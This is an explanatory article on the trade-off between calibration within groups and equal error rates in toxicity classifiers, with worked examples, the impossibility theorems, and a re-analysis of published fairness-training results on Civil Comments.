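# Calibration, equal error rates and the failure of overconstrained training in classifiers for online harm

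## What do calibration and equal error rates mean for a classifier that flags harmful posts?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates from the text of a post how likely the post is to be hateful, harassing or otherwise harmful. Social networks, newspapers and forums use such models because their users write far more than moderators can read. The models wrongly flag harmless posts more often when the posts are about certain groups of people or written in certain dialects, and they miss abuse more often when it is aimed at certain groups.

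Two of the standards researchers use to judge this unevenness are calibration within groups and error-rate balance. Calibration within groups requires that, among posts with the same score, the same share be harmful in every group. Error-rate balance requires that harmless posts be flagged at the same rate in every group, and that harmful posts be missed at the same rate. A classifier that makes mistakes cannot meet both standards when harmful posts are more common in one group than in another.

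### From text to decision

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* and report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

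The comment "You are an idiot" may receive a score of 0.8 from Perspective, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic, according to documentation that a user quotes in a GitHub discussion. Whoever runs the site chooses a threshold, and software flags every post that scores above it. A reply in the same discussion suggests starting at 0.7, which would flag this comment, and moving the threshold up or down depending on which kind of mistake the site can better tolerate.

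What happens to a post after classification varies. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Unitary's vendor guide, *How to select thresholds*, suggests that some customers may want two thresholds, a high one for automatic blocking and a lower one for review. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7, our comment would go to a human reviewer.

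A flagged post might wait a while for review, because reviewers can handle only part of the queue. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of ordering the queue. The common way puts the posts with the highest scores first, and the alternative puts the most uncertain posts first. Uncertainty is measured as s(1 − s) for a score s, which peaks at 0.5, so a post at 0.8 (uncertainty 0.16) waits behind one at 0.5 (uncertainty 0.25). Ordering by uncertainty gave better results overall, under the generous assumption that reviewers never make mistakes.

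With the same classifier, a higher threshold for removal takes down fewer harmless posts but leaves more harmful ones up. Meta announced such a change in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). The choice of threshold matters more as software does more of the moderation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to AI-first enforcement, in which people keep the high-impact decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts.

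All this treats the score as a probability, which is doubtful for Perspective. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Suppose 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in that balanced set are toxic. Only 9.6% of the Wikipedia discussion comments that Kivlichan and colleagues used were toxic. If toxic and non-toxic comments there each had the same spread of scores as in the balanced set, only about 30% of those scoring 0.8 would be toxic. A score can therefore be calibrated for one population of posts and badly off for another, even when the two populations are groups on a single site.

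### Two groups in one table

In this invented example, a classifier gives each post a score of either 0.8 or 0.1, and the site flags every post that scores above 0.5. People have labelled every post as harmful or harmless, and for now their labels count as the truth.

| | Group A, harmful | Group A, harmless | Group B, harmful | Group B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (flagged) | 240 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
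| Score 0.1 (not flagged) | 60 | 540 | 80 | 720 |
| All posts | 300 | 600 | 160 | 740 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful posts by all posts | 300/900 = 33.3% | 160/900 = 17.8% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged harmless posts by all harmless posts | 60/600 = 10.0% | 20/740 = 2.7% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | missed harmful posts by all harmful posts | 60/300 = 20.0% | 80/160 = 50.0% |
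| Precision | flagged harmful posts by all flagged posts | 240/300 = 80.0% | 80/100 = 80.0% |

Technical papers often use the term recall for one minus the FNR, which is the share of harmful posts that the classifier finds. Recall is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In group A, the classifier flags 60 harmless posts. These are 10% of the group's harmless posts, so the FPR is 10%, and that is the chance that a harmless post will be flagged. They are also 20% of the group's flagged posts, so a moderator reviewing those posts will find that one in five is harmless.

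A classifier is calibrated within groups if, for every group and every score s, a fraction s of the group's posts with that score are harmful. The classifier here meets this condition exactly. Among posts scoring 0.8, 240 of 300 are harmful in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. Among posts scoring 0.1, 60 of 600 are harmful in group A and 80 of 800 in group B.

Error-rate balance, which the literature also calls equalised odds, holds if every group has the same FPR and the same FNR. Here it fails on both counts. A harmless post in group A is nearly four times as likely to draw a flag as one in group B, and a harmful post in group B is two and a half times as likely to escape. (A weaker standard, equal opportunity, asks for only one of the two rates to match, usually the FNR. The table fails that too.)

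Balance can also be defined without a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines it as equal average scores across groups, measured separately for harmless and harmful cases. The scores in the table are unbalanced on both counts, since harmless posts average 0.17 in group A and 0.12 in group B, and harmful posts average 0.66 in group A and 0.45 in group B.

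### Three meanings of "group"

Groups A and B have not yet been specified. The literature uses the word "group" in at least three ways, and who a mistake harms depends on which meaning is used.

A group most often consists of the people a post mentions. A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, groups comments from Wikipedia discussion pages by the identity words in them. Annotators had labelled as toxic 37% of the comments that contained words about sexuality, well above the share in the whole collection. A model trained on such data can come to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. A false positive then hurts people who write harmlessly about the group, often its own members. Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. A false negative leaves up an attack on the people mentioned, so both errors tend to harm the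 same community.

A group can also consist of the people who write the posts. A false positive then silences the author. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services, give the misclassification of African-American English as an example and warn that it drives speakers out of the conversation. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) raises the same concern about gender-queer writers and names reliance on keywords as a common cause. A false negative spares the author of an abusive post and harms the person attacked, who may belong to any group. Equalising the FNR across groups of authors therefore means that the classifier misses abusive posts from each group at the same rate, but it does not guarantee that potential victims get equal protection.

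Whether a post is harmful can depend on who wrote it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. This gap was largely due to reclaimed slurs, insults that a community has taken over for its own use, so whether they are hateful depends on who is supposed to be speaking. They accounted for 8 of the 13 wrong flags, and the test included them only for some groups.

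The communities also disagree among themselves. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was small, with 21 completed tasks, and was not meant to be representative. Still, every rate in the table above depends on labels, and people disagree about how to label posts like these.

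The third meaning is the language of the post. BSR, a consultancy that Meta commissioned to examine its conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The wrongful removals hurt Palestinians who were trying to report what was happening to them, and the resulting penalties made their later posts harder to find. Missed posts hurt the people they attack or endanger, who may not speak the language. Meta (2022) reported that it had since launched a Hebrew classifier, and Meta (2024) listed the routing of Arabic posts by dialect as still in progress.

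BSR also noted that missed violations are harder to measure than wrongful removals. Users can appeal a removal, but a miss leaves no such record, so estimating an FNR requires labelling posts that nobody flagged. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for Twitter, using a random sample of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, all from the same day. Hateful tweets made up 1.0% of the German-language sample, 0.3% of the Indonesian-language sample, 1.7% of the sample from India and 0.2% of the sample from Kenya. At 0.3%, 20,000 tweets contain about 60 hateful ones, which is a small number for estimating an error rate.

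Training collections look nothing like this. *Cyberbullying Detection with Fairness Constraints* (Gencoglu, 2020) used tweets in which the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 9.0% in Polish to 39.7% in Spanish. A base rate describes a dataset and how it was collected, so it is a poor guide to how a population behaves.

### Why anyone would want each of them

Calibration matters in practice because calibrated scores "mean what they claim to mean" within each group, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. Suppose that only 150 of the 300 flagged posts in group A were harmful, instead of 240. Half the flags in group A would be wrong, compared with a fifth in group B, and a moderator who knew this would have good reason to distrust a score of 0.8 in group A and set a higher threshold for that group. With calibrated scores, moderators can use one threshold for everyone and can interpret a 0.8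 without knowing which group the post came from. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) describes a classifier that lacks this property. Its score of 0.85 is less reliable for a comment that mentions white people than for one that mentions no group.

Calibration may seem beside the point to someone whose harmless post has just been removed. In the table, the 600 harmless posts in group A face a 10% risk of being flagged, compared with 2.7% for the 740 in group B. The writers in group A did nothing to deserve the higher risk; their posts score higher because they resemble other people's abuse. Error-rate balance addresses this complaint because it compares harmless posts with harmless posts and harmful posts with harmful posts. Harmless posts in both groups then face the same risk of removal. If the groups are the people mentioned in the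 posts, abuse of either group is also equally likely to be missed. The calibrated classifier in the table catches four in five harmful posts in group A but only half of those in group B, and it would be hard to persuade the people targeted in group B that calibration makes up for this.

### Equal error rates without any detection

A constant predictor, a classifier whose output does not depend on the post, can achieve equal error rates without detecting any harm. If it gives all 1,800 posts in the table a score of 0.1, none of them reaches the threshold. The FPR is then 0% and the FNR 100% in both group A and group B, and the classifier finds none of the 460 harmful posts. A constant score of 0.8 flags every post, so the FPR is 100% and the FNR 0% in both groups, but the classifier is no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

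Calibration would expose the trick, since no single score can equal both 33.3% and 17.8%, but plain accuracy might not. The predictor that flags nothing classifies 1,340 of the 1,800 posts correctly, or 74%. At the 0.7% average prevalence of hate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, it would be right 99.3% of the time. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) call that term vague in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*.

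Gencoglu, who trained cyberbullying detectors under limits on the gaps in their error rates, warned that overly strict limits can lead training to a constant predictor, a model that gives the same output for every input. He wrote that the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, may also keep oscillating instead of settling.

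## Why can calibration and equal error rates not hold together?

Gencoglu's warning about overly strict limits rests partly on the mathematical result that calibration within groups is incompatible with error-rate balance. The result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk ratings nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that both claims were true of the same data and traced the conflict to a difference in base rates, as 51% of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Specialists in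 educational and employment testing had encountered similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026).

### The theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues consider a classifier that sorts cases into bins and gives every case in a bin the same score. Their examples are defendants, patients and people who see advertisements, but the same mathematics applies to posts. They require calibration within groups and balance in average scores. They split balance into two conditions, balance for the negative class (harmless posts) and balance for the positive class (harmful posts).

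They prove that a classifier can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have the same base rate.

Perfect prediction means that a classifier's input features always determine whether a post is harmful, so the classifier can give every harmful post a 1 and every harmless post a 0. A classifier that uses only text cannot do this when the same words are harmful from one author and harmless from another, as happens with reclaimed slurs.

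If the base rates are equal, a classifier can meet the conditions by giving every post the base rate as its score, but those scores don't help separate harmful posts from harmless ones. A more informative classifier that meets the conditions may not exist. If posts with identical features must all get the same score, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which generally makes the search impractical for large datasets.

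The theorem assumes that the true probability of harm is known for every combination of features, so more training examples would not remove the conflict. It also holds however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same limits, so a site could not avoid them by replacing its classifier with moderators.

### A proof by adding up scores

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter proof, using versions of the two error rates that need no threshold. The generalised FPR is the average score of a group's harmless posts. The generalised FNR is 1 minus the average score of the group's harmful posts, so if those average 0.66, it is 0.34. For a classifier that outputs only 0 and 1, these are the ordinary FPR and FNR. The two balance conditions are equivalent to equal generalised FPRs and equal generalised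 FNRs across groups.

If a classifier is calibrated for a group, the group's scores add up to the number of its harmful posts. In the invented example above, 300 posts in group A score 0.8. Their scores add up to 240, and 240 of them are harmful. The sum of the scores matches the number of harmful posts at every score, so it also matches for the whole group, and the group's average score equals its base rate, m.

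Group A has 300 harmful posts among 900, so its scores add up to 300. If the classifier were perfect, all 300 points would belong to the harmful posts. In fact the harmful posts have only 198 of them, and the other 102 belong to harmless posts. Whatever the harmful posts lack, the harmless posts must have. The number of harmful posts times the generalised FNR therefore equals the number of harmless posts times the generalised FPR. Dividing both sides by the size of the group gives

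m × generalised FNR = (1 − m) × generalised FPR,

or

generalised FNR = (1 − m)/m × generalised FPR.

In group A, m is one third, so (1 − m)/m is 2, and the generalised FNR of 0.34 is twice the generalised FPR of 0.17. In group B, m is 17.8%, so the factor is about 4.6, which matches the generalised FNR of 0.55 and generalised FPR of 0.12.

On a graph with the generalised FPR on the horizontal axis and the generalised FNR on the vertical axis, every calibrated classifier for group A lies on a straight line from the origin with a slope of 2, and every calibrated classifier for group B lies on one with a slope of about 4.6. The perfect classifier is at the bottom of each line. The constant predictor, which gives every post the group's base rate m, is at the top, with a generalised FPR of m and a generalised FNR of 1 − m. Among calibrated classifiers for the same group, a better one sits lower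 on the line, so both of its generalised error rates are lower. Moving a threshold, by contrast, lowers one error rate but raises the other.

The two groups must be at the same point on the graph to have equal error rates. Their lines have different slopes and meet only at zero, where the classifier makes no errors. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide and the conflict would disappear. The proof holds even if each group has its own classifier, so training a separate model for each language would not help.

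Matsui Smola and Smola reach the same conclusion by starting with equal error rates. Suppose harmful posts have an average score of 0.60 and harmless posts 0.15 in both groups. The average over all posts is then 0.30 in group A and 0.23 in group B, only because group A has a larger share of harmful posts. Calibration would require these averages to match the shares of harmful posts, which are 0.33 and 0.18. The scores are therefore too low on average in group A and too high in group B.

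In general, equal error rates make the gap between the groups' average scores equal to the base-rate gap multiplied by the distance between the average harmful score and the average harmless score. Here that distance is 0.45. Calibration requires the average scores to differ by the whole base-rate gap, so the distance has to be 1, which only a perfect classifier achieves. (By a similar argument, equal error rates combined with identical overall distributions of scores leave no information about harm in the scores.)

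This argument holds under a weaker condition than full calibration. If a classifier overestimated harm by five points in both groups, the groups' average scores would still differ by the whole base-rate gap, and the conflict would remain. Matsui Smola and Smola credit this stronger version to Stewart and colleagues (2024).

### When the conditions hold only roughly

No site needs its error rates to match to the last decimal, so it matters whether the conflict survives some slack. Kleinberg and colleagues let each of the three conditions fail by a small proportion ε. They prove that either the base rates then differ by at most f(ε), or harmful posts score at least 1 − f(ε) on average in each group, where

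f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With ε at 1%, f(ε) is 0.105, so either the base rates are within 10.5 percentage points of each other or harmful posts have an average score of at least 0.895, which would take an extremely good classifier. With ε at 5%, f(ε) is 0.318, and the theorem no longer rules out much. The largest gap in base rates in Gencoglu's Twitter data, between Polish (9.0%) and Spanish (39.7%), is 30.7 points, which is still within the 31.8 points allowed.

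The formula gives a loose bound, but the two lines on the graph give a tighter one for any particular pair. Suppose that a classifier is exactly calibrated for Polish and Spanish tweets, and that its generalised FPRs and FNRs each differ by no more than five percentage points. Hateful tweets would then need an average score of at least 0.85 in Polish and 0.90 in Spanish. A five-point tolerance therefore barely helps an ordinary classifier when the base rates of the two languages are this far apart.

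### The same conflict among flagged posts

Precision is what matters to a moderator working through a queue of flagged posts, who does not see average scores. Chouldechova found an equation that relates precision to the base rate and the two error rates.

Take a group in which a fraction m of posts are harmful. The classifier correctly flags a fraction m × (1 − FNR) of all the group's posts. If precision is 0.70, every 70 correct flags come with 30 wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times 30/70. More generally, it is the number of correct flags times (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing the wrong flags by the harmless posts, which are a fraction 1 − m of the group, gives the FPR:

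FPR = m/(1 − m) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR).

For group A in the invented example, this is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 10%, as in the table. The equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any classifier at any threshold, calibrated or not, as long as the classifier flags at least one harmful post. If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same, and only m/(1 − m), the odds that a post is harmful, can differ. The ratio of the two groups' FPRs must therefore equal the ratio of their odds.

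Researchers often call both Chouldechova's result and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem "the impossibility theorem", but they are different results. Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions compare average scores and involve no threshold. Chouldechova's equation applies to flags at one threshold and doesn't depend on how far scores exceed it.

A calibrated classifier can therefore have different precision in different groups. Suppose that a site's scores are perfectly calibrated in two groups, and that it flags every post scoring above 0.5. In one group, 100 of the flagged posts score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6, so precision is 0.75. In the other, 20 score 0.9 and 180 score 0.6, so precision is 0.63. Precision was equal in the earlier example only because every flagged post had the same score. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, let precision differ between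 groups so that they can build calibrated scores that lead to decisions with equal error rates.

The exceptions also differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work that restates Chouldechova's result, lists them as equal base rates and a perfect classifier. But precision, FPR and FNR can all be equal under a weaker condition than perfection, if the classifier never flags a harmless post. A filter that catches only the most blatant 75% of abuse in every language, and nothing harmless, has a precision of 1, an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 25% in each. It still fails calibration within groups, because the share of unflagged posts that are hateful depends on the language. With the base rates in Gencoglu's data, 2.4% of the unflagged Polish tweets would be hateful, compared with 14.1% of the unflagged Spanish ones.

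If a classifier makes wrong flags, moving a shared threshold is unlikely to equalize error rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The two precision curves nearly coincide, but the gap in error rates does not close at any threshold.

### Three languages

The table applies Chouldechova's equation to three of the languages in the tweets that Gencoglu used, to show how large the conflict can become. Each of the last three columns gives the value that one measure must take in each language if the other two are equal across the languages. These values are calculated, not measured on a trained model.

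| Language | Base rate | FPR if precision is 0.70 and FNR 25% | Precision if FPR is 10% and FNR 25% | FNR if precision is 0.70 and FPR 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 9.0% | 3.2% | 0.43 | 25% |
| English | 26.2% | 11.4% | 0.73 | 79% |
| Spanish | 39.7% | 21.2% | 0.83 | 89% |

The FPRs in the third column differ between Polish and Spanish because hateful tweets are more common in Spanish. Of 10,000 Polish tweets, 900 are hateful, and the classifier finds 675 of them. At a precision of 0.70, it also flags 289 of the 9,100 harmless tweets, or 3.2%. Of 10,000 Spanish tweets, 3,970 are hateful, and the classifier finds about 2,978. At the same precision, it also flags 1,276 of the 6,030 harmless tweets, or 21.2%. When precision is fixed, more correct flags mean more wrong ones, and in Spanish the wrong flags fall on fewer harmless tweets. A harmless tweet in Spanish is therefore nearly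 seven times as likely to be flagged as one in Polish, even though 70% of flags are correct in both languages.

Equalising the error rates leaves moderators with flags that are less reliable in some languages than in others. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 25% in every language, 57% of the Polish flags are wrong, compared with 17% of the Spanish ones. If a site removed flagged tweets automatically, most of the Polish tweets it removed would be harmless.

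The last column keeps both precision and the FPR equal, at the level the classifier reaches in Polish. Few sites would choose this, because the classifier would then find only about a fifth of the hateful tweets in English and a ninth of those in Spanish.

Gencoglu's tweets came from Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, merged seven existing datasets and reduced their various labels to hate speech or not. The Polish tweets came from only 86 users, because the original dataset focused on the most popular accounts. Huang and colleagues list 37.0% of their English tweets as hate speech, well above Gencoglu's 26.2%, although the two English collections are almost the same size. If the English rate were 37.0%, the English FPR in the third column would be 18.9% instead of 11.4%, close to the Spanish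 figure. Much of the apparent conflict between English and Spanish therefore depends on which count of the English labels is right.

### How large the conflict is

The conflict is much smaller when base rates are close. In the comments that Gencoglu used to study gender bias, 15.0% of those mentioning men were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those mentioning women. If a classifier has a precision of 0.70 and an FNR of 25% for both groups, its FPR must be 5.7% for comments mentioning men and 5.1% for those mentioning women, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points. If it instead has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 25% for both groups, its precision must be 0.57 for comments mentioning men and 0.54 for those mentioning women.

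A gap of 0.6 points would be hard to detect. Gencoglu's percentages imply that his test set had about 5,700 harmless comments mentioning men and 6,900 mentioning women. With samples of that size, the standard error of the measured gap would be about 0.4 points. The theorem has little practical importance for these two groups.

The level of the base rates matters as well as the difference between them. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of precision, FPR and FNR that two groups could have without differing by more than a chosen tolerance. With no tolerance, they found combinations only where the base rates were equal. With some tolerance, they found more for base rates of 40% and 50% than for 10% and 20%, although both pairs are ten points apart. This may be because Chouldechova's equation uses the odds, which differ by a factor of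 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second.

Base rates on a live platform are usually far below 10%, and at such rates the conflict can produce a very small gap in one measure and a large gap in another. The *HateDay* base rates are 1.0% for German and 0.3% for Indonesian. If a classifier had a precision of 0.70 and an FNR of 25% in both languages, its FPRs would be 0.32% and 0.10%, and few people would object to a gap of 0.2 percentage points. But a classifier with an FPR that low is hard to build. If the FPR were 1% in both languages and the FNR stayed at 25%, precision would be 0.43 in German and 0.18 in Indonesian, which means more than four in five Indonesian flags would be wrong.

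A better classifier also narrows the gap. If precision in Polish and Spanish rose from 0.70 to 0.90 and the FNR stayed at 25%, the FPRs would fall to 0.8% and 5.5%, and the gap between them would shrink from 18 points to less than 5. A harmless Spanish tweet would still be nearly seven times as likely to be flagged as a harmless Polish one, because the ratio of the two FPRs depends only on the base rates.

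The equation also helps interpret a measured gap. Suppose an audit found that a classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless comments about women and 5% of those about men. The precision or the FNR would have to differ between the groups, because the base rates in Gencoglu's data would by themselves make the FPR slightly lower for comments about women. The auditor would need to find out which of the two differed.

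## How large are the gaps between groups in real toxicity classifiers?

### Where the base rates come from

Some groups attract more abuse than others, and people who abuse a group often name it, so identity words are common in hateful posts. In some datasets they hardly appear anywhere else. One example is HateXplain, a dataset of posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. While preparing their audit of commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences with neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech. The share was 63% for "Asian" and 97% for words such as "Muslim" and "Islam", so the dataset gives a model hardly any harmless sentences about Muslims to learn from.

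The way researchers collect posts can widen the differences. Random samples contain few hateful posts, so researchers often search for slurs and other keywords. A search for slurs against one group returns mostly abuse of that group and little of its ordinary conversation. The group then has a high base rate in the dataset even if it receives no more abuse than other groups. The hateful posts in a dataset can also come from very few authors. Hartmann and colleagues report that one person wrote 90% of the racist tweets in one collection.

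Annotators can also raise a group's base rate by misreading its dialect. Someone unfamiliar with African American English may mistake a friendly use of a reclaimed slur for an insult. Sap and colleagues (2019) and Davidson and colleagues (2019) drew attention to racial bias in this field. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, cite Sap's work as evidence that moderation systems may disproportionately penalise speakers of African American English. Earlier research focused on identity words. Dixon and colleagues (2018) built 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, from templates such as "Being gay is great", and Borkan and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million real comments for the same kind of testing.

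### When the labels are biased

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts in a dialect that annotators often misread. A hundred of the posts are harmful, and the annotators label those correctly, but they also label 90 of the 900 harmless posts as harmful. The group's base rate in the labels is then 19%, while the true rate is 10%. A classifier calibrated to these labels gives the posts an average score of 0.19.

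Equal error rates do not protect against annotators' mistakes. A classifier that copied the annotators exactly would have a measured FPR and FNR of zero in every group and would be perfectly calibrated, so it would meet both standards at once. It would still flag one in ten harmless posts in the dialect. A classifier that judged every post correctly would leave up 90 harmless posts that were labeled harmful, so its measured FNR for this group would be 90/190, or 47%. Training it to reduce this figure would teach it to flag those harmless posts.

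Wrong labels are common enough to affect real measurements. Hartmann and colleagues reread about 2,000 apparent mistakes by the five services they audited. They judged that 13% of Perspective's apparent false positives were hateful and that 12% of the apparent false negatives from Amazon's service were not.

### One model trained in three ways

Surana measured calibration and errors for each group on Civil Comments, the archive of a news-commenting platform that closed in 2017. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that about 8% of the archive's comments are toxic and that at least ten people rated each comment. Surana labeled 200,000 comments as toxic or harmless using a cutoff of half the raters, then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 of them and tested it on another 20,000.

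Standard training minimises the average loss over all comments, so the most common kinds of comment have the most influence. Reweighting gives each comment a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, capped at 50. The groups here combine an identity with a label, such as toxic comments mentioning Muslims. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) updates the groups' weights after every batch and raises a group's weight faster when its loss is high, so training concentrates on the groups where the model does worst.

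Surana measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, Surana sorted scores into 15 bins of equal width and found the absolute difference between the average score and the share of toxic comments in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of comments in each bin. An ECE of 0.10 means scores are off by ten percentage points on average.

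After standard training, the model looked excellent overall, with an ECE of 0.013 and an error rate of 5.35%. The table shows how much higher or lower both were for comments that mentioned each identity than for the 18,217 "background" comments, which mentioned none. Surana did not report all the error gaps for comments mentioning Jewish people.

| Identity mentioned | Test comments | ECE gap, standard | ECE gap, reweighted | ECE gap, Group DRO | Error gap, standard | Error gap, reweighted | Error gap, Group DRO |
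|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 | +0.199 | +0.217 | +0.205 |
| Black | 146 | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 | +0.167 | +0.228 | +0.147 |
| Muslim | 247 | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 | +0.093 | +0.069 | +0.070 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 | +0.165 | +0.126 | +0.137 |
| Jewish | 83 | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 | +0.116 | – | – |
| Christian | 474 | +0.032 | +0.049 | −0.008 | +0.038 | +0.017 | +0.012 |
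| Female | 566 | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 | +0.036 | +0.041 | +0.038 |
| Male | 506 | +0.033 | +0.085 | +0.010 | +0.051 | +0.059 | +0.059 |

The standard model misclassified about a quarter of the comments mentioning white people, compared with about one in twenty overall. It was also worse calibrated for all eight identities than for the background, by 0.029 to 0.134.

Reweighting helped the model rank harmless comments about identities below toxic ones. When Surana compared harmless comments mentioning white people with toxic background comments, the toxic comment had the higher score 78% of the time after standard training and 88% after reweighting. But toxic comments mentioning white people outscored harmless background comments less often after reweighting, 83% of the time instead of 95%.

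Calibration also worsened, with gaps of up to 0.232. After reweighting, the average score for harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but about 10% of them scored above 0.9, compared with 0.5% after standard training. The score for a remark that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that automatically removed comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore take down far more harmless comments mentioning white people with the reweighted model.

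Group DRO brought all eight ECE gaps close to zero, but only because calibration became poor everywhere. Surana reports an ECE of 0.134 overall and 0.118 for the background, which are hard to reconcile. The background makes up 91% of the test set, so the remaining comments would need an ECE of about 0.30 to produce the overall figure, and none of the eight identities comes near that. Surana may have calculated the two figures differently. Training was also unstable, and the background still held 83% of the weight after a fix, so this is a weak test of a method designed to concentrate on the worst-off group.

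Adjustments after training did not solve the problem. Setting a separate threshold for each identity barely reduced the standard model's error gap for comments mentioning white people, from 0.199 to 0.197, and increased the gap for Muslims from 0.093 to 0.112. Handing the 30% of comments with the least certain predictions to people cut the standard model's error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the error rate among comments mentioning white people stayed at 14% or more no matter how many comments were handed over, because the model made many of its mistakes there with high confidence.

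### How much of the calibration gap is sample size

ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives ten comments a score of 0.3. On average, three would be toxic, but by chance the number will often be two or four, and the distance between the score and the observed share averages 0.11. With 1,000 such comments, it averages 0.01. These chance errors do not cancel out across bins, because ECE ignores their direction. For a well-calibrated classifier, the excess is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so a sample 100 times smaller has about ten times the excess.

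The identity groups in Surana's test set have between 83 and 566 comments. If the background's ECE of 0.0099 were due entirely to chance, the expected ECE for a sample of 83 comments would be about 0.147. Surana measured 0.144 for the 83 comments mentioning Jewish people. The same calculation gives 0.080 for comments mentioning white people, where Surana measured 0.087. The measured ECE was below the calculated one for the other six identities.

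This is a rough check. Some of the background's ECE is probably real miscalibration, which makes the calculated values too high. But comments about identities are harder for the model to classify, which adds noise and makes the calculated values too low. Even so, sample size could explain most of the gaps after standard training.

Surana's 95% confidence intervals for these gaps do not rule this explanation out, even though they all exclude zero. Surana calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test set, and each draw adds noise that raises ECE further. The gap for comments mentioning Black people was 0.085, close to the bottom of its interval of 0.077 to 0.180, as one would expect if the resampling had inflated ECE.

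Chance alone does not explain the largest gaps after reweighting. For comments mentioning Black people, the gap is 0.230, near the middle of its interval of 0.168 to 0.306. With 146 comments in 15 bins, chance would produce an ECE of at most about 0.13, even if every label were a coin toss. Reweighting did make calibration worse for this group, and the same reasoning applies to comments mentioning white people.

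Group DRO's near-zero gaps may partly reflect the way chance affects ECE. Chance inflates ECE much less when scores are badly wrong. If ten comments score 0.3 but the true share of toxic comments is 18%, the true error is 0.12 and the measured error averages 0.14. Chance adds only 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the perfectly calibrated classifier. When a model becomes badly calibrated for everyone, chance therefore adds little to the ECE of small groups, and the gaps can shrink even if the groups' true calibration has not become more equal.

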